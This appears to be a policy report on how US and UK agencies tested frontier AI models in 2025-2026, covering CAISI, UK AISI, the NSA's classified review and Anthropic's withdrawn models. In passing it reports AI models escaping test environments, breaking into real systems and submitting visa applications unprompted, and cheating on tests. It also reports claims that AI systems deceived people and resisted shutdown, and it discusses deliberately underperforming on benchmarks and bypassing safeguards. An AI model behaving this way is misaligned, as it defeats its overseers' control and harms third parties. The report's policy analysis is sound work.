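In November 2023 the American and British governments each set up an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. In 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Their testing is voluntary, as the NSA's review of cryptography papers was, and neither body can make a developer hand over a model or delay its release. Both have kept testing American models, but they now differ in how much the public learns from the tests.

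### What left the American remit

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In the statement announcing CAISI's new name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick treated national security both as an old excuse for regulation and as the reason to keep testing. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated "under the guise of national security", but promised that CAISI would keep commercial models "secure to our national security standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

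The body changed its name again in autumn 2026 to match President Trump's preference for "Super Intelligence" over "AI". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its current remit is to lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The body also compares American models with foreign ones and checks adversaries' models for backdoors, hidden features that could let someone else control or exploit a system.

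CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If CAISI has to argue abroad that American models need little regulation, it has a reason not to find them dangerous at home. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

The remit does not mention bias or fake images, although the safety institute worked on AI-generated content in 2024. It also leaves out the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes, but CAISI has returned to that danger as a security problem. Its researchers have written about models that cheat on tests, and in October 2026 it joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in publishing guidance on AI incidents (NSA, 2026). The guidance covers incidents during training and evaluation, and several models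 had escaped their test environments that summer.

### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements with the safety institute in August 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on the models' abilities, their safety risks, and how to reduce those risks.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson confirming that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements continued in updated form.

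CAISI kept its access to models before release and gained the same access from three more developers. Its stated purpose changed more than its access did. The May announcement lists the aims as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and helping the government understand AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". The same test can serve both safety and competition, but officials may interpret the result differently depending on which goal they have in mind. If a new American model is unusually good at hacking, that is a reason to delay its release and also a sign that the United States is ahead.

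Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A normal model would refuse many of the tasks in a hacking or weapons test, so its score would partly measure its refusals. Testing a version without refusals shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards or stolen its weights. It does not show how hard the safeguards are to bypass, so testers also need to try to bypass them in the finished product. A version without refusals is dangerous to share, which gives developers a reason to prefer testers with secure premises.

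Experts from other agencies can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The safety institute set it up in November 2024, so the American government was already testing models for national security risks before Trump returned to office. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret information, such as how real attackers work. But they may then be unable to tell the developer's safety staff why a model failed.

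By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total includes tests done before and after release, and NIST did not say how many there were of each, which models failed, or whether any developer changed its plans as a result.

The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements. Within a week the Commerce Department had removed its announcement, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. The department gave no explanation. NIST had published the same announcement, so the removal concealed little, but outsiders have only a press release to learn what the developers agreed to.

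### The June 2026 order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story.

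According to the Journal's sources, officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The sources also described a dispute over who should do the testing. The order assigned a classified review of frontier models to the NSA and other agencies, and some officials thought this duplicated CAISI's work. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

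Security concerns justify withholding some results more than others. Details of how an unreleased model breaks into computers could help an attacker, or help a rival government choose which model to steal. Once a company has released a model, attackers can test it themselves, so a general statement of its abilities would help them little. The pause on all public reports was therefore broader than security required.

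Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June to ask that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers. He also noted that CAISI had publicly exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that American businesses could avoid them.

CAISI was soon publishing again, though not about American models. The dates below come mainly from NIST and its list of the centre's publications.

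| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the pause |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
| After 14 August | CAISI publishes an item on GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai |
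| October | CAISI, the NSA and CISA publish guidance on incidents |
| 24 November | CAISI publishes draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its user |

In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), still said that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, since the first assessment of a Chinese model came out 38 days after the Journal's report. But NIST lists no assessments of American models since the pause. Officials may have lifted the order for Chinese models, or never meant it to cover them.

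The order may also have changed less than it seemed to. The latest pre-deployment evaluation on NIST's list was done jointly by the American and British institutes under their old names, so it dates from before February 2025. CAISI has mentioned American models since then, including as points of comparison, but by June 2026 it had apparently gone more than a year without publishing a full pre-release test of one. Most of its 40 or more evaluations were therefore out of public view even before the order made this practice a White House decision.

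### What the public reports contain

The reports on Chinese models show what CAISI can publish without revealing how to carry out an attack. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it came out in June. Its general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier.

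The evaluators also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. It seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but this matters less than it would for a model available only through its developer's servers, because people who run GLM-5.2 on their own computers can get around the safeguards anyway.

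CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a 91 per cent chance. The scale lets CAISI compare models it ran on partly different tests, but a model's score is less certain if it is based on only a few.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that CAISI and UK AISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot hosted it. One of these tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack. The most serious outcome is being able to run any code on the target, which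 Kimi K3 never achieved. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

The second test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They also warned that the simulation had no defenders, did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and deliberately included a route to the target.

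The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards but left Kimi K3's on. This could have made Kimi K3 look weaker than it was, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The report also gives the American models' average results, but not a full account of any one model, so a customer or critic could not use it to decide whether a particular American model was safe to release.

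### What the UK dropped and kept

The British institute narrowed its remit more explicitly. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes the institute's new focus as harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material. The institute said that bias and freedom of speech were outside its scope.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was more worried about accidents than about bias. It argued that a body concerned only with misuse would be like an aviation inspector who checked only the pilot and not the aeroplane. The group said that AI systems had already deceived people and resisted being shut down, and that a malfunction in a power grid or a weapon could do great harm without any attacker.

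In 2025 the British institute dropped bias from its remit but kept the danger of a model acting against human wishes, which it classed as a security issue. In July that year it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Work on preventing AI-generated child abuse material also appeared to continue, according to a researcher quoted in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*.

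UK AISI has also continued to publish, and in July 2026 it released its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. On short tasks that test a single skill, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, which was released seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

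CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's hacking abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, so two government testers broadly agree. The newer estimate rests on one leading model, and the next leading model could be further behind or closer. If the estimate is about right, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed American model will be available four to seven months later in a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. A public warning about the closed model would give defenders that long to prepare, but a secret one would reach only those the government chose to tell.

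Like CAISI, UK AISI depends on developers for access to their models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that this access can include American models with their safeguards switched off. Many of UK AISI's findings reach the public through system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had.

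Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute does the work better. The cards are only indirect evidence, because developers decide what to include and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. Money probably explains some of the difference. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts the funding gap at eight times, but it counts only CAISI's regular $10 million a year. The British institute also has closer ties to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director.

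### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators can publish without the White House's permission, but developers decide whether to give them access and can set conditions on what they reveal. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that claims about AI safety "still rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that companies select. That is a fair criticism of testing outside government, though it overlooks CAISI and UK AISI. A vendor that hopes for more work has a reason not to embarrass its client. The federation wants a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently.

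Some outside work needs no special access. Carnegie Mellon developed ExploitBench openly, and the US and UK governments later used it to test Kimi K3. Scale AI, a company that sells testing services, built a benchmark with CAISI. Scale's independence is limited because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Experts wrote the questions, and Scale keeps them private so that developers cannot train models on the answers. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best reached about 67 per cent.

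Scale's researchers expected models to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit, and to answer when the benefit was high and the risk low. They found no such pattern, and models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. This suggests that the models are poor at distinguishing which questions to refuse, but it does not show that a novice could make a weapon with their help. Testing that would require comparing people who use a model with people who do not. CAISI's draft guidance covers this kind of research on "uplift", the help a model adds to what a person could already do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comments on the guidance until February 2027.

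In its partnership with Scale, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale expects the government to interpret the results and decide on policy. Scale wrote the test and published its overall findings, including those for American models, while CAISI was publishing no assessments of its own on those models. A partner can therefore keep some information public when an agency does not. But Scale reported only general patterns, and the government still decides which dangers matter most.

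Outside evaluators have no right to the secret intelligence that TRAINS members can bring to a test, and their objections have no official force. CAISI's official status gives it less of an advantage than it might seem to, because nobody has to follow its advice either. CAISI staff tested one of the Anthropic models covered by the June 2026 export order shortly before the model went offline, but Transformer reports that the results seem to have had little influence on what happened.

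A draft congressional bill, the Great American AI Act, would put CAISI in charge of licensing independent auditors and require frontier developers to hire one, though developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The bill would also authorize $100 million for CAISI. As of July 2026, its sponsors had not introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

### Did the security framing protect testing or narrow it?

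The American institute could easily have disappeared in 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety regulation, and the institute faced possible staff cuts. Axios reported that it would probably turn from safety to speeding up AI. But it kept its place in NIST, continued testing and signed up more developers. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a response that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan and industry support.

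The focus on security gave people who disliked AI regulation a reason to support AI testing. Budd, for example, defended CAISI as a way to help American companies and expose weak Chinese models. In late June 2026 the House science committee took up an AI Security and Innovation Act that would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The same politicians would probably not support a body that mainly studied bias.

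It is less clear that the new framing saved CAISI. The companies also wanted it to survive, perhaps because they preferred one friendly point of contact in Washington to several unfriendly ones. CAISI's work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons survived best, and it was already about national security. The new name may have protected that work, but it did little for CAISI's other work.

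The security framing also brought CAISI closer to officials who could influence what it publishes. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while supporters think closer ties might bring more money and attention. CAISI is in a poor position to resist. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

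The British case suggests that calling the work "security" does not automatically make it secret. UK AISI put the word in its name and had a former intelligence official in charge, yet it kept publishing. The British government also has less to hide, since the leading models are American. The American reports stopped because particular White House officials had a reason and the power to stop them, and no law required CAISI to publish.

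Both governments still evaluate models before deployment, and the US has extended these evaluations to more developers and added testing in classified settings. Britain has dropped tests for bias, and CAISI's remit no longer mentions bias. CAISI no longer publishes its findings on American models, but it still publishes its methods and its findings on Chinese models. Outside evaluators continue to work, mostly on terms that developers set.

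## The classified review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 made the NSA the main judge of which new models the government should examine before release. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, a week before CAISI was reportedly told to pause its public reports. Both the NSA's test and the score that brings a model under review are secret. Developers take part voluntarily, as they do in CAISI's testing agreements. By December, though, the NSA had also asked three of them to stop a line of research, and nobody had publicly explained what law, if any, authorized the request.

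### What the order says

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text of the order, much of which is about defending computers. The order directs agencies to protect their own networks and sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury where companies and officials can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. It also calls for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

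Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up the review. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but Commerce is not one of the lead agencies.

The first step is a classified benchmark, a set of scored tasks that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies then set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, rules on each model or does both. The natural reading is that the director does both, since the order gives neither job to anyone else.

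A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered while it is still in development. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft reportedly set 90 days. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers do.

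The 30 days come before the partners' access, which comes before public release. A developer that wants its partners to have a model on 1 October could give it to the government at the start of September, and the public might not see it until November. The order does not set a length for the partners' stage. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still be consistent with the order's text.

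The order does not specify what happens if the reviewers find something alarming. It sets no pass mark, grants no power to delay a release, and requires nobody to tell Congress or the public what the tests found. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under a general provision, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order to appeal.

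The last clause of section 3 stops officials from reading the section as a licensing law, but not from using a different law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls against two Anthropic models.

### The unpublished framework

Officials had finished the framework by the 60-day deadline of 1 August, but they did not publish it. The companies that went to the White House that month to clarify the rules presumably know the main terms. Outsiders have only the order's description of what the framework should contain and whatever officials choose to mention.

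Officials have said little about the review. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). That goes further than the order, which provides for access only to covered models. But the NSA needs access to some other models too, because it can't tell whether a model crosses the threshold without testing it. In September Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

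Smaller labs, legislators and researchers have complained about the secrecy. A small lab can ask the government about a particular model, but it has to plan training and launch without knowing even roughly where the threshold is, while a large lab that talks to the NSA every week can make a good guess. Legislators deciding whether voluntary review is enough cannot see how the review works. Researchers might be able to improve the test, but the order lets officials decide whether any researchers see the results.

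### Should the test be secret?

There is a good case for keeping the tasks secret. A foreign government that saw a list of the attacks that worry the NSA would learn what to look for in its own models, and perhaps which American systems are weak. Developers could also train on the tasks, deliberately or because the text had ended up in their training data, and the scores would then be a poor measure of what their models can do. Scale AI kept its chemistry questions private for the same reason.

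A developer might also prefer a low score, because a model below the threshold avoids the review. If the developer knew the tasks, it could make the model do badly on them without weakening its other hacking abilities. This is harder to do when the developer doesn't know the test.

The argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't tell whether the test is any good. Small choices in test design, such as the number of attempts, can change the result. When CAISI and UK AISI tested whether the Chinese model Kimi K3 could take over a simulated company network, it succeeded in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, the chance that it would fail ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so another team running the same test could easily conclude that the model was unable to do it. With 50 attempts, the chance that it would fail every time falls to about 0.5 per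 cent. Outsiders could judge how much weight to put on the result because the two institutes published the number of attempts. Nobody outside the review knows how many attempts the NSA makes, or whether it switches off a model's safeguards first.

The government could satisfy most of both arguments, because they are about different things. It could keep the tasks secret and still publish the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, the general kind of ability that makes a model covered, and how many models it has reviewed. The limits on accidental nuclear explosions are a precedent, since Congress could print them in 1990 without revealing how to build a warhead. Publishing the exact threshold is harder to justify, because it might help a developer stay just below it. But the framework also covers procedure, such as how a developer asks for a ruling, and an adversary would probably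 gain little from reading that.

### What the test leaves out

The order's threshold depends only on cyber abilities. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it. Section 3 also does not mention loss of control, the danger that a model acts against the wishes of the people running it.

Cyber tests are partly relevant to loss of control, because a model would probably need to be good at hacking to escape its developer's computers. A cyber test therefore identifies some of the models that could do the most harm if they escaped. But it only measures how well a model can attack a system when asked. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in whether they would attack one unprompted.

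The government has begun to look at these risks but has not changed the test. Trump's Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects. These are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, which the order already covers, and biosecurity and "model control and accountability", which it leaves out. The task force has 120 days from 15 October, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

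CAISI's remit still includes biological and chemical weapons, so the government does test models for those risks, but they do not count towards whether a model is covered. The NSA has not announced adding other dangers to its classified benchmark, and the order's text would not obviously allow it to designate a model on those grounds.

### The European AI Office

The European Union wrote its powers over frontier models, and a threshold for identifying them, into a published law, the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

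The AI Office's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, one day after the American framework was due. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. The Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

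The European scheme also covers more kinds of danger. The code of practice that accompanies the Act asks developers to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The American test has the advantage of measuring what a model can do. The European threshold is based on the amount of computing used in training, which is a crude substitute, and a developer with more efficient methods could build a dangerous hacking model that falls below it. The NSA can also use intelligence about real attackers that a civilian office in Brussels is unlikely to have, and it sees a model before even the developer's partners do. Europe's openness also has limits. The Act protects trade secrets, so the public may not see everything an evaluation finds, and it exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security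 purposes.

Developers in Europe can still read what the AI Office may demand of them and challenge its decisions in court, and critics can point to powers it has failed to use. In the United States, developers and critics don't know exactly what the NSA has committed to doing, so it is hard to tell when it has failed to do it.

### Where incident reports go

Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to report anything that goes wrong, but in the summer of 2026 several of them announced that their models had broken into real systems during tests. The public learned about some of the year's most serious failures of control from the companies responsible, while CAISI was publishing no assessments of American models and the NSA was publishing no assessments at all.

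Those disclosures were voluntary, and the government soon decided that it wanted earlier notice. In October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notice, "inadequate corrective action" or "a failure to take responsibility", Stan reports. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its refusals).

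Such a system would be useful because a company that finds its model inside somebody else's network may want to investigate for weeks before saying anything, and the government could use that time to warn other possible victims. But reporting an incident to a Pentagon official doesn't inform the public. Nothing announced so far stops companies from also publishing the incidents they report, and they might continue to do so. Or they might decide that telling the government is enough, particularly if officials ask them to keep quiet during an investigation.

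Fear of prosecution could discourage reports too. Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. A developer whose model broke into a computer by accident is an unlikely target, because the main federal hacking law covers intentional or knowing acts, but the developer's lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a weak source because it is a news item on a software vendor's site, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such relief would encourage candour, but it would also make reporting to the government more attractive than reporting publicly, unless companies had to do both to qualify.

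### The NSA and code-breaking research

The NSA's influence over developers extended beyond the 30-day review. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks between the administration and the leading labs that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it.

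VandeHei could not establish whether all three complied. In a Reuters story published the same day and carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources said that all three had paused at the NSA's request. Google's research had come to a near standstill in November, and one of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

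On 2 December, in a joint statement with CISA and the national cyber director, the NSA publicly disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", though it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including the three labs, joined the government in urging organizations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Tech giants issue urgent AI encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal."

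Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published their own statement, saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics "while testing unreleased models". The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates. Both were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used encryption.

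The NSA has drafted rules for such work and shown them to AI companies. According to Reuters' sources, people in the industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, the NSA might see any significant finding first, and companies might have to limit what their customers can do. Reuters could not find out whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

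Whether safety testing can continue depends on what exactly the labs have paused. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' code-breaking abilities "to learn what they can do before we release them" and to give defenders time to act, which is a form of pre-deployment evaluation. If the pause covers only attempts to turn a known weakness into a working attack, these tests can continue. If it covers any work that might reveal a new weakness, the government has asked developers to stop checking for one of the most dangerous abilities a model could have. The companies' statement does not mention a pause, but it does not appear to support one, since it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

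### Whether the pause makes sense

VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime" but also calls the government's handling of encryption "smart, proactive thinking". A practical method for breaking common encryption would be among the most valuable things a spy could steal from an AI company, and the labs are largely responsible for their own security. The NSA also has expertise no other agency can match, and it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected.

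Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Another Reuters source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a Chinese lab could find the same weaknesses early in 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of that year, and many other organizations will take longer. A pause in America can delay theft, since nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been developed, but it doesn't delay an independent discovery in China. Its value therefore depends on how likely theft is. During a pause, defenders also miss out on whatever the labs would have learned about which systems to fix first.

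Defenders are already short of that information. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government will not say which kinds of encryption are affected. Prince advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods on today's web, are both affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the hidden discovery might be an attack that works on common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word in a special sense.

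Cryptographers call a method broken once someone finds an attack faster than the best one its designers allowed for, even if the new attack is impractical. The best general attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 would be a major result, but a machine doing a billion steps a second would still need about 40 trillion years to carry it out. An attack that took 2^60 would need about 37 years on that machine, or less than two weeks on a thousand of them. A bank told only that a method is "broken" can't tell whether the attack is practical. Soghoian fears that organizations will rush to switch methods and take down important systems in the process.

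The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If it saw every new attack first, it could use one before anyone else knew about it. Soghoian argues that the government's existing procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret favours secrecy. He wants NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, to speak for the government, and independent cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to talk. There is no public evidence that the NSA knew of these weaknesses before the labs did, or that it has exploited them. The December warning counts somewhat in its favour, and Soghoian himself says the NSA has been the most useful source of technical information.

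### On what authority

Executive Order 14409 provides for access to finished or nearly finished models but disclaims any licensing of their "development", so it does not give the NSA the power to stop research. Other laws might do more. The Commerce Department controls exports of encryption technology, even to foreigners inside the United States, but Reuters treats this as a separate agency's job and reports no export-control order. Classification is a doubtful tool, because the 2009 executive order that governs it applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls. One of Reuters' sources nevertheless said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified. Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research would not help them much, since it excludes companies' proprietary work.

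For now, the request seems to work because the companies go along with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that who sees such work, and when, is "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make". Altman may well believe that, but OpenAI also has reason to stay on good terms with officials who have already used export controls against a competitor. Under the voluntary review of cryptography papers that began in 1981, researchers could read the rules, appeal to a panel and publish even if the NSA objected. The labs have no published rules and no known way to appeal.

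VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name the models or say how officials did this, and the total may include the two Anthropic models in the export order. A voluntary review cannot formally reject anything, so if the report is right, developers have been treating the NSA's objections as binding. The United States would then have something close to the licensing system that Executive Order 14409 says it does not create.

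The order added a cyber test before release, run by a well-qualified agency, and kept the test's criteria and results from the public from the start. In cryptography, developers have tightened their refusals and the security of their models, while publishing less and perhaps testing less. Outside evaluators' only role under the order is to receive whatever officials decide to share. Incident reporting was still partly public at the end of 2026 because the companies had chosen to make it so. Developers could still hold a model back, but VandeHei's account suggests that they were no longer entirely free to release one.

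## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw a frontier model for the first time. Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department's order lasted 18 days and led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, but officials never published the standard that the earlier safeguards had failed to meet.

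### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers sent most cybersecurity requests to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organizations use its best hacking models to find flaws in their own software. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

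Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

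Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reports.

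On Friday 12 June, by Anthropic's account, the government called the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide, while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

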